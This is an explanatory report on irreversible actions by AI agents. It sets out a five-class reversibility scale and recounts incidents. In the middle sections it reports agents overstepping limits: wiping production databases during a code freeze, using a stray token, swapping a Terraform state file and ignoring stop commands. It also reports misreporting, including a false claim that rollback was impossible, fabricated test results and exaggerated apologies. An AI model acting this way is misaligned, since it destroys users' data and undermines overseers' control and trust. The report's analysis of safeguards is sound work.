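# Irreversible actions that AI agents can take today

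## What makes an agent's action irreversible

An AI agent is a program that can act as well as produce text, and is built on a language model. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages. People use agents to write and deploy software, answer customers, make bookings, send reminders and trade.

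Many of the changes agents make are easy to undo, but some are not, such as deleting a database that has no copy, settling a payment, or emailing a confidential document to a stranger. An action is irreversible if the people responsible can neither undo its effects nor adequately compensate for them with the means they have. Irreversibility therefore depends on the circumstances of an action, not on the command alone. The same deletion may ruin a firm that kept no backup but only inconvenience one that did.

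### How an agent acts

A language model affects other systems only through its output. To use a tool, it produces a call containing the tool's name and arguments. A second program, the client, sends the call to a server, which carries it out and returns a result. The model receives the result before producing its next call. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out this sequence as part of the specification of MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its examples include a tool that looks up the weather in a city and one that runs any database query it receives. Calls to both tools have the same format, and a query that empties a table looks much like one that counts its rows. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person be able to refuse any call.

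A server carries out a call if the caller's credential (a password, key or token) permits it, regardless of the reason for the request. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the cloud provider Railway, summed up his company's interface as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs". A mutation is a request that changes something. Ordinary deployment scripts rely on this behaviour.

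Software teams usually keep two versions of a system: production, which real users depend on, and staging, a copy for testing. Deleting a database in staging does little harm because the team can rebuild it, but the same call in production may destroy the only record of a customer's bookings. Whether the call affects production depends on which system its arguments specify and which systems the agent's credential can access, and the agent can be wrong about both.

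In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, ran into mismatched credentials while working in staging. According to the company's chief executive, whose account is retold in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. It used a token that it had found in an unrelated part of the company's files and that worked in production. The volume held the production database and its volume-level backups, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

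The case also shows how much the undo window matters. This is the time during which someone can still cancel an action or restore its effects. According to Abdelwahab, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while a deletion through the programming interface took effect at once. Railway eventually recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour window to both methods.

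MCP lets a server attach four hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it reaches outside a closed domain (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server supplies no hints, clients are supposed to assume the worst on all four. The hints aren't binding, so a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files with it. They also don't cover who could undo an action, how much money or effort that would take, or how long it would remain possible.

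### Three conditions for exact restoration

Waghmare and Sufi try to supply that missing information in *Can You Undo It?*, a preprint dated November 2026. They first set three conditions for restoration, which means returning the affected thing to exactly its earlier state.

An agent's action is reversible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history that the responsible party can open or in a copy made before the action. That party must also already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

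Each condition can fail while the others hold. An audit log may record every value an agent overwrote without giving anyone the right to restore them. At PocketOS, only the provider could recover the data, so the second condition failed for the customer. The third condition covers disclosure, where information reaches someone who wasn't meant to have it. A backup can't reverse disclosure, because restoring a file doesn't change what its reader knows.

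The conditions cover only calls that succeed as requested, not tools that malfunction. They also don't account for work that other people do between the call and its reversal. In the same preprint's experiments with files, Git (a system for tracking versions of code) and databases, restoring an old state sometimes erased a colleague's later changes.

### Five classes, from no effect to irreversible

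From these conditions Waghmare and Sufi build a scale of five classes, each with a suggested rule for how freely an agent may act.

| Class | Name | What recovery takes | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, since the call changes no outside state | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
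| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical state | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing suffices: disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never without explicit authorisation |

For an agent that manages a firm's private price list, reading the list is R0. If the agent saves a copy, confirms that the copy exists and then changes a price, the edit is R1, because the agent can restore the old version with its own permissions and no outsider has seen the new one. Without a confirmed copy, the edit does not qualify as R1. In the preprint's file tests, the same edit became R4 when the save failed, and the test system withheld it.

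Deleting the list when no copy exists is R4 because the first condition fails. Emailing it to a customer leaves the firm's file unchanged but is also R4, because the customer then knows the prices, and removing the message from the sent folder does not undo that.

A call with several effects is classified by its worst effect. An unknown tool counts as R4 until someone classifies it. Whoever runs the agent may move a tool to a lower class if they record a reason, unless the action discloses something.

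The scheme is less reliable for unintended side effects. For example, moving a meeting in a shared calendar may send a notice to every guest. Waghmare and Sufi classify such a change by whether someone can reverse the change itself, and they ignore incidental notices. They concede that the boundary between a notice and a disclosure needs clearer guidance. It does, because a reader who counts every notice as a disclosure would move a large part of the scale up to R4.

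### Compensation and severity

Compensation is a second action that offsets the first but leaves a difference. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) defines an action as reversible if some later inverse action leaves the world exactly as it was before. Its example is creating a file, which can be undone by deleting it. The paper defines an action as compensable if it has no exact inverse but some further action brings the world to an acceptable state. Booking a ticket is compensable, for example, if it can be cancelled for a fee.

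The word "acceptable" leaves room for disagreement, and published schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. *Task-State Governance* (2026) likewise treats a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) lists email as irreversible because the system running the agent cannot restore the earlier state alone, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Knowing the content of the message resolves most of this disagreement, since a correction repairs a wrong meeting time fairly well but does nothing for a leaked price list.

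*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) puts a number on the loss that remains after compensation. It describes a gate that checks a tool call before it runs and refuses the call if its recovery score is below 0.80. A human curator gives each undo step a confidence weight *w* between 0 and 1. If the step only compensates, the curator also assigns a loss *l* for what it fails to repair, such as a cancellation fee. The step then scores *w*(1 − *l*). With full confidence and a loss of 0.3, the score is 0.7, so the gate refuses the call. An irreversible step scores zero, and a sequence scores no better than its weakest step. The numbers are a curator's judgements, and *POLAR* calls the resulting recovery path a hypothesis, not proof that recovery would work.

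Reversibility is also separate from severity, the amount of harm an action does. An email with a misspelt greeting can't be recalled, but it does almost no harm. If an agent switches off a service for a day, the service may be fully restored afterward, but nobody could use it that day. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the harm that a hijacked agent can do in an office suite. On its scale, creating a calendar event is reversible but can reach level 4 if the event has an outside participant, while deleting a local file is irreversible but reaches level 3 at most.

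A further objection is that one scale cannot capture everything an operator needs to know about a call. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) points to idempotence, the property that repeating a call has no further effect. Deleting a record is idempotent, but adding one to a counter is not, because a repeated call gives the wrong total. If the connection drops just after an agent orders a payment, the agent cannot tell from its own records whether the payment went through, and a second attempt may pay twice. The call's reversibility class does not determine whether the agent should retry. This seems to be a fair criticism of the five classes, but hardly a reason to abandon them.

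### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can call on 20 MCP servers into five classes. They put 333 tools, about three-fifths, in R0, which means the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, 31 are in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 (57 per cent) in R4, the class labelled irreversible.

These labels are drafts written with AI assistance, and the only check on them is weak. Sufi, a coauthor, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. The preprint states openly that this is not independent agreement.

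The review upheld 58 of 68 labels at the two ends of the scale but only 17 of 80 in the three middle classes, for an overall match of 51 per cent. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so it overstates the disagreement across the registry. Weighting each class by its actual size, using the preprint's figures, gives a match of roughly 74 per cent.

The labels held up worst in R1, where the review upheld one of 31 and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Under the suggested rules, R1 is the last class in which an agent may change something without asking first, so if the reviewer is right, that class is nearly empty. He may be wrong, since the differences depended on assumptions about who might have seen a change, who could carry out the recovery and whether to count possible failures, although the AI-proposed ratings also contained at least one plain error. Still, two people who know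 the scheme well could not agree on which changes an agent can safely make alone, at least from the written descriptions of the tools.

MCP's own hints are not enough to determine how reversible an action is. For 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, mechanically translating the hints into the five classes gave a different label from the registry's. None of the translated labels were R2, because the hints cannot express compensation.

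The registry also counts each tool once, regardless of whether or how often agents call it. This draft inventory therefore shows what agents could do, but not how often they do it.

### Where the idea came from, and why later correction is not enough

The question is older than language models. In classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, an action counts as reversible if some further sequence restores the state before it, as Kang and colleagues recount. The idea of compensation comes from databases. Zhai and colleagues trace their classes to the saga pattern that Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987, in which a long transaction consists of steps that each have a compensating step. Research on side effects in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, added penalties. Relative reachability, which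 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, lowers an agent's reward when its actions reduce the set of states it can still reach. A robot that smashes a vase on the way to its goal can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how a system can learn from experience which actions are irreversible. A neural network predicts which of two events came first, and if it is confident enough that one always precedes the other, the system treats the step between them as irreversible and either penalises it or rules it out.

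Developers can easily correct today's agents by rewriting their instructions, retraining the model or clearing a mistake from the working context, but these corrections affect only the agent's later actions. Zhai and colleagues distinguish an agent's context, which a developer can always cut back to an earlier point, from its effects on the world, which may be impossible to undo. If a user changes their mind halfway through a task, an agent that has only read files and made restorable edits can easily start again. An agent that has already sent the wrong contract cannot fully meet the new request, and neither could a better model put in its place.

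The same paper also estimates a whole task's exposure from its reversibility ratio, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. At a ratio of 0.75, according to the paper, an agent that takes *n* actions should expect at least *n*/4 of them to cause some unavoidable loss if they conflict with a new instruction. That follows only if the agent uses its less reversible tools at least in proportion to their number. An agent with three search tools and one payment tool has a ratio of 0.75, but it may search a hundred times and pay only once.

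Their argument about the single action does not depend on that count. If neither a more capable model nor a later correction can undo an action, the remedy has to be in the tools and the order of the steps. Zhai and colleagues propose adding compensating functions to the services agents call, making actions reversible by default, and leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. *Cordon* (2026) applies similar reasoning to messages and network requests. It holds them in a staging area until a check approves their release, so the system can still discard them.

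## Deleting databases and files

AI agents have deleted company databases, a developer's source code and a law professor's lecture notes. The owners got their data back in the three best-documented cases, but in two of them only the hosting company could restore it. Those two deletions were hard to reverse (R3) rather than irreversible (R4) on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, although for about a day neither owner could be sure the data was recoverable.

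### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps. He spent nine days having it build a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a university blog's repost of a press report. The app and the database ran on Replit. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and later found that the agent had erased the database. It held records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported.

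In a post that SFist (2025) reproduced, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent "in development" had deleted data from the production database. The agent could therefore write to the live records while it was still building the app, and did not have to look for a credential. The exact command isn't public. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin did not post his precise prompts or the full sequence of events, so his account is the only source for the wording of the freeze.

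After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted, described a rollback that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and also reverses database changes. Masad called it a one-click restore. Lemkin could therefore have undone the deletion from the start, and the main obstacle was the agent's false statement that he couldn't. Someone who believed it might have given up the records or spent weeks collecting them again.

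The Stack also doubted that "production" was the right word for what it considered a quickly made pet project. That doubt is fair when judging how much harm the deletion could have done, but it doesn't change how the deletion happened. In response to the deletion, Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, and Masad promised a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code.

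### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he gives an hour-by-hour account of his own case and blames himself for most of it.

The accident centered on a state file from Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description. The state file lists the servers and databases that Terraform manages. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the description, even if it already exists. The command `terraform plan` shows the proposed changes, `terraform apply` makes them, and `terraform destroy` removes what the state file lists.

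On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Claude had advised him to keep the site separate from his course platform, but he put both in the same Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also recently changed computers, and the Terraform state file was still on the old one.

The agent ran the plan and began to apply it. Grigorev saw a long list of new resources and stopped the agent, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from the old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources.

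The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which listed the production system. It then wrote that it could not finish the job with the command-line tool and would run `terraform destroy`, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This seemed logical to Grigorev, and he let the agent run the command. It would have removed what Terraform had just built, but because the agent had replaced the state file, it removed the course platform.

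The missing state file caused Terraform to create duplicate resources, but the destroy command could delete production only after the file was restored. Fortune (2026) identified the root cause as a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which explains the duplicates but not the loss.

The command deleted the database, its network, the load balancers and the servers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Its automated snapshots disappeared with it. AWS's event log still listed a 2 a.m. snapshot, but Grigorev could not open it. He upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 per cent to his cloud bill. Support staff told him that the request had instructed AWS to delete everything, including snapshots, but they found one snapshot on their side that his console did not show. They restored it about 24 hours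 after the deletion.

Grigorev writes that he had already started planning how the current course could continue without its data. The loss would have been permanent for older courses.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion, introduced in the previous section, is the only one of these cases with a long first-hand account from each side. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a little over 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway recovered the database. Railway published its reply after the recovery.

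The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it found a token that PocketOS had created only for adding and removing custom web domains. It used the token to send Railway a single web request containing the command `volumeDelete` and the identifier of a storage volume. Railway's interface did not require confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

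Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token could have been narrower. Crane writes that every Railway token gave full access and that customers had long asked for narrower ones. Abdelwahab says that this token covered the whole account but that narrower kinds already existed, some limited to one project or one environment. He concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. If he is right, a token confined to staging would have stopped this call. PocketOS still may not have been able to get a token that could only change domains, because the limits he describes mostly restrict which systems a token can reach, not which operations it permits.

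They also differ on backups. Crane quotes Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and he says the newest copy he could recover was three months old. Abdelwahab says Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer sets up their own. The old interface that the agent called had deleted the backup entries along with the volume, so the backups looked unavailable on the customer's screen. Both accounts can be true, since the provider had other copies after the ones visible to the customer were gone.

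Press reports vary more than the two principals' accounts do. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS used the agent on live infrastructure instead of in a test environment, while Crane describes a staging task that reached production through the token. Techzine reports that recent months of data could not be fully recovered. That matches the situation when Crane wrote, with a three-month-old copy in use, but Abdelwahab later said that the customer was running again "with all their data".

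Recovering all the data did not undo the disruption the deletion had already caused. The agent deleted the volume on Friday 24 April, and on Saturday morning people arrived at rental offices to collect cars, but the staff had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

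### Files on personal computers

A hosting company may have a backup of a customer's database, but there may be no backup of the files on a laptop. In the largest reported loss of this kind, a developer wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. His account is the only evidence, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that he has since removed the post.

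A user asked an agent to make 11 repairs to software that analysed stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the last one involved rebuilding a test copy that contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. These pointed to the live files. The cleanup followed them and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 should have been deleted.

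The project's local Git repository also lost its stored file contents and history. Its index, which lists the file names, survived, so Git could list thousands of files but could not restore any of them. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* reports, citing Anthropic's documentation, that Claude Code's own undo feature tracks changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but not files that the agent deletes, moves or copies with shell commands.

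Another developer, Sebastien Guillemot, lost a 700 GB home directory while trying to make deletion safer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that he wanted a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. The agent tested whether the script would refuse dangerous targets, including his home directory, and the script correctly flagged them. But the test's cleanup step reused the variable that held the dangerous target and deleted the home directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other records.

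During this work, Anthropic's software had switched him from the newer Claude Fable to Claude Opus 4.8 because it classified the script as risky. Tom's Hardware suggests that the weaker model may have contributed to the error. That is possible, but one run with one model isn't enough to establish it.

The loss was smaller for William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. When he returned, Claude had left a message saying it had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes, and asking whether he could restore them from Dropbox. He was able to restore them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

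### An inbox and a television season

One widely reported case should be treated with more caution. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, posted about an OpenClaw agent "speedrun deleting" her inbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, in her case a Mac mini. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. By her account, it deleted more than 200 emails from her main inbox and kept going despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, until she ran to the computer.

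The evidence for this is Yue's own account and her screenshots. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that "hundreds" of emails were lost, but its summary is machine-written and adds no independent confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page is more careful, and its headline states only that the agent "reportedly tried" to delete her emails. Yue had little to gain from a story that embarrassed her, so the basic sequence is believable. Whether the deletion was irreversible depends on whether the messages went to a folder from which she could retrieve them.

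The television case is weaker evidence about agents. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had erased a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the backup system had failed but the raw footage survived, so editors had to cut the whole season again.

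TV4's explanation changed during the day. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no "independently acting" agent was to blame, which did not rule out an agent that somebody was directing. Finally, the channel announced that its investigation had found human error at Mastiff, "not AI". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* treats the role of AI as disputed, which seems right. The loss of the edit caused actual harm, with months of work to repeat, but nobody has shown publicly that an agent caused the loss.

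### How the deletions happened

The remaining cases, other than the television season and the inbox, differ in the agent's instructions and in which copies survived.

| Case | Limit on the task | Copies lost with the original | Where a copy survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr | Change nothing during the freeze | None reported | Replit's own checkpoints |
| DataTalks.Club | Delete only the duplicates | Automated snapshots | At AWS, hidden from the customer |
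| PocketOS | A staging task, with no request to delete | Backups on the same volume | At Railway, hidden from the customer |
| 48,000 files | Work on copies only | Contents of the local Git repository | None reported |
| Guillemot | Clear temporary files | Not reported | Git, session logs and other records |
| Baude | Update page numbers | None reported | Dropbox |

In four of these cases, an ordinary command deleted data through a reference that pointed somewhere unexpected: a state file, a volume identifier, a Windows junction or a reused variable. Grigorev read `terraform destroy` on the screen but could not tell from it which system would disappear. To catch the error, he would have had to check which resources the state file then listed. A simple approval prompt is therefore less useful than it sounds, unless it shows exactly what will be deleted.

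The agents also had access to far more than their tasks required. Replit's agent could access live records while building an app, and the PocketOS token, meant for managing domains, covered an entire account. On a personal computer, an agent that runs commands as the user can normally delete whatever the user can. For example, an agent asked to renumber pages could also delete a syllabus if it has ordinary access to the folder.

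Written instructions failed in two ways. Lemkin's freeze and Yue's request to wait were plain prohibitions, and by their accounts the agents violated them. The developer who lost 48,000 files says his agent was apparently trying to work on a copy, as he had asked, but did not recognise that the copy led back to the originals. Even a model that followed instructions perfectly would make that mistake if it misread the folders.

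Neither kind of instruction limits what the agent's credential permits. Crane makes this point when he calls system prompts "advisory, not enforcing". He also cites a December 2025 incident in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and a Cursor agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. He writes that a member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the product's planning mode.

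Copies stored alongside the original data did not help when an agent deleted it. At DataTalks.Club, one request deleted the database and its snapshots, and at PocketOS the backups were on the volume that the agent removed. The developer's Git history was on the same disk as his files, where the same cleanup could reach it. People mostly recovered their data from copies that the agent's commands did not reach, such as AWS's hidden snapshot. Delayed deletion also helps because it leaves a copy in place after the command succeeds.

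### What agents write afterwards

Several of these agents produced an apology or explanation afterward, which headlines tended to call a confession. In the best-known example, from PocketOS, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record".

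A language model answers a question about its earlier behaviour by the same process that produces its other output, using the conversation, rules and command log it receives as input. Nothing in that process ensures that the answer reports what caused the behaviour. A question that assumes wrongdoing also invites an admission of it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be sceptical of details of the incident because the chatbot had supplied some of them.

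In its reply, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands that the user had not requested. As quoted, the rule concerns Git commands, such as those that overwrite a project's history, so read literally, the agent did not break it by deleting a Railway volume. The agent did act without being asked, which the log and both companies' accounts support. Its claim that it broke every principle it had is an exaggeration, although many people have since repeated it as a finding.

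Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when prompted to rate the damage, scored it 95 out of 100, according to Tom's Hardware. The score is not a measurement, and "panicked" is a word people often use for their own mistakes in the text that models learn from. The agent's factual claim about rollback was false. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page also lists fabricated test results and fake data among the reported faults, another reason not to rely on the agent's account of the incident. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

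An agent's promise not to repeat a mistake offers little protection. OpenClaw's agent told Yue "It won't happen again", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. Even if the software had saved that promise as a standing instruction, it would have been the same kind of instruction that had just failed.

An agent's report can still be useful. Baude's agent correctly told him what was missing and where a copy might be. The developer who lost 48,000 files got a message that began with an instruction to stop and read. Early notice helps because people are more likely to recover deleted data before anything overwrites it or an undo window closes. What an agent writes before it acts can be even more useful. Grigorev's agent announced the destroy command and gave its reason while he could still have refused.

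### Who was at fault

Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups. In his view, PocketOS had followed industry recommendations by using the most capable model on sale, writing explicit safety rules and running the agent through a leading coding tool. Abdelwahab, responding for Railway, puts more weight on the agent. He writes that nobody told it to delete a database and that it bypassed Railway's existing protections by calling an old interface directly. He still concedes most of the practical points, since Railway changed that interface within days and promised to review how it presents tokens.

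Many developers blamed the operators instead. In a Hacker News discussion of Grigorev's article (dsr12, 2026), one commenter called it insane to look at a Terraform plan only once it was already running. Tom's Hardware blamed the same incident on improper supervision. On Reddit, the prevailing view was that the developer should have kept a copy of the 48,000 files on a remote service such as GitHub. The Stack suggested that Lemkin should have read the manual. Fortune (2026) wrote that being "caught out" made Yue the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

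These critics are right that a separate backup would have prevented most of the lasting damage, but careless beginners aren't the only people who get into this kind of trouble. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* points out that Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it. Yue's job is to make AI systems follow instructions, and she had reason to trust the agent after it had behaved well on a test inbox for weeks. Agents save time largely because users stop watching every step, so a defence that depends on constant attention is likely to lapse in ordinary use.

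The platform is arguably most to blame for the SaaStr deletion, because Masad himself said that an agent in development should never have been able to touch production data. Grigorev probably deserves most of the blame he accepts, since he overruled the agent's advice to keep the systems separate and then allowed the destroy command. But the agent had swapped the state file without his noticing, and the command would otherwise have been far less destructive. At PocketOS, the agent acted on its own initiative, but it could delete the volume only because the company had left a powerful token in a file and Railway carried out the request immediately.

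Blaming the model settles little between the people involved, because a model can't pay compensation or lose a customer. Whether the model is at fault does matter when choosing a remedy. If it were the whole problem, a better model or a firmer prompt might be enough, but those who had to prevent a repeat did not rely on that. Replit separated its databases, and Railway delayed deletions made through its API. Grigorev moved his backups outside Terraform's control and revoked the agent's permission to run commands. He now runs every destructive command himself.

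## What decides whether deleted data comes back

Deleted data comes back only if a copy still exists and someone who can restore it learns of the deletion in time. A database and its host can keep several kinds of copies, each of which protects against only some losses.

### The layers of copies

Whether deleted data comes back depends first on whether the database itself can undo the deletion. Databases group commands into transactions, and a user can cancel a transaction until it is final. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) shows that products differ in what cancelling undoes. If an agent opens a transaction, drops a table (removing the table and all its rows) and then cancels, PostgreSQL and SQLite bring the table back. MySQL and MariaDB make the transaction final before any drop, so cancelling doesn't restore the table.

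By default, most of the databases studied cannot undo a transaction once it is final. Cassandra is an exception, since it takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for 480 seconds, unless the command specifies immediate removal. Neither safeguard helps if a command deletes only some of a table's rows.

Automatic snapshots of the whole storage volume cover that case. Customers of Railway, PocketOS's host, can schedule daily snapshots that last 6 days, weekly ones that last 27 and monthly ones that last 89, according to Railway's *Backups*. But wiping a volume also deletes its snapshots, and customers can restore a snapshot only to the same project and environment.

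A change log records every change to the database in order. It can recover changes made between two snapshots, but it needs a full copy as a starting point.

A separate backup is a file of exported data that the customer can keep anywhere. If someone deletes the volume or the entire project, only exports stored elsewhere survive, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*.

The last option is the provider's internal copies, such as Railway's "disaster backups", but these are hard to rely on because customers can't inspect them. In *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told a customer that "we do not maintain automatic snapshots or backups of volumes". Perhaps Railway keeps the disaster backups for failures of its own equipment and doesn't normally use them to undo a customer's mistake.

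### A backup at 02:00 and a deletion at 11:00

Suppose an online shop backs up its database at 02:00 every night, and an agent drops the orders table at 11:00. Restoring the backup recovers every order placed before 02:00, but none from the next nine hours. At 40 orders an hour, the shop loses its records of 360 orders, which staff would have to rebuild by hand, as happened at PocketOS.

With a change log, the shop can restore the 02:00 copy and replay the logged changes up to just before the agent's command. It has to stop there because the log also contains that command, and replaying it would drop the table again.

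This method has limits. According to Railway's *Point-in-Time Recovery*, a customer can go back about four weeks with PostgreSQL and seven days with MySQL, but never to a time before the first full copy made after they switched the feature on. Turning it on after a deletion therefore can't bring the deleted data back. Railway's MySQL service uploads its log about once a minute, so if the agent destroyed the whole volume at 11:00, the shop might lose the last minute of orders. With PostgreSQL, if the log's storage fails for a long time, the software eventually discards log files to keep the database running, which can leave a gap in the log.

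How long a restore takes also matters. Railway advises customers to practise a restore and record how long it took and how old the copy was. If the shop's restore takes four hours, nobody can look up an order until 15:00, even if every order comes back.

### Railway's 48-hour window

Before the PocketOS deletion, Railway delayed deletion only for volumes deleted through its web dashboard. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* explains that a dashboard deletion started a timer and sent the administrators an email. The system restored the volume if someone cancelled in time and otherwise destroyed the data on disk. The same code deleted a volume immediately whenever a request did not specify a delay.

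A customer encountered the difference eleven days before PocketOS did. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the programming interface (API) on 13 April and losing production data. A Railway employee replied that the call "performs an immediate, permanent deletion without a grace period". The public thread doesn't show whether the data was recovered. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the danger probably applied to anyone using the API.

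After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the same 48-hour delay to API deletions (*Changelog #0288*). Abdelwahab adds that the company now also delays deleting a volume's backups. If this rule had applied in April, someone at PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion on Saturday morning, when the missing bookings were discovered.

The 48-hour window still covers only deleted volumes. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) asked for help with a replaced volume in *Production Data Loss* and was told that a deleted volume can be restored within 48 hours but a wiped one has "no path forward". The window also doesn't cover data deleted by commands inside the database. In *Volume data loss*, a forum thread from September, a customer's volume was intact but its tables were empty. The customer had never set up backups, and Railway's support bot replied that there was no snapshot or log to restore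 the tables from.

Recovery also depends on someone noticing the deletion within the 48 hours. During that time the volume is frozen, and administrators can recover it through a link in the email sent to them, according to a reply from the same bot in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. If an agent deletes a volume on a Friday evening, the window closes on Sunday evening, before many offices open.

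The delay can also confuse whoever requested the deletion. One customer complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API reported success without mentioning the 48-hour delay. The volume was still listed, so the customer assumed the call had failed and tried again, five times in all. An agent could easily draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful command, such as a wipe.

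### Scripted mistakes on four databases

Those cases don't show how much depends on the database and how much on the model. Kaya and colleagues tried to separate the two. Without using a model, they first ran 22 scripted mistakes, such as dropping a table or deleting every row, on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Every 50th record in their invented shop was a protected row. They counted a permanent loss if such a row was missing or wrongly altered afterward and the database's own undo could not repair it.

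Without backups, protected rows disappeared permanently after 17 of 21 applicable mistakes on PostgreSQL, 18 of 21 on MySQL and on MariaDB, and 15 of 17 on SQLite. The cancelled drop described above was the only mistake whose results differed between products.

The mistakes were then repeated with the minimum backup that each vendor's documentation describes. That backup was a full copy plus a change log for PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, and a copy of the file for SQLite. Every protected row came back.

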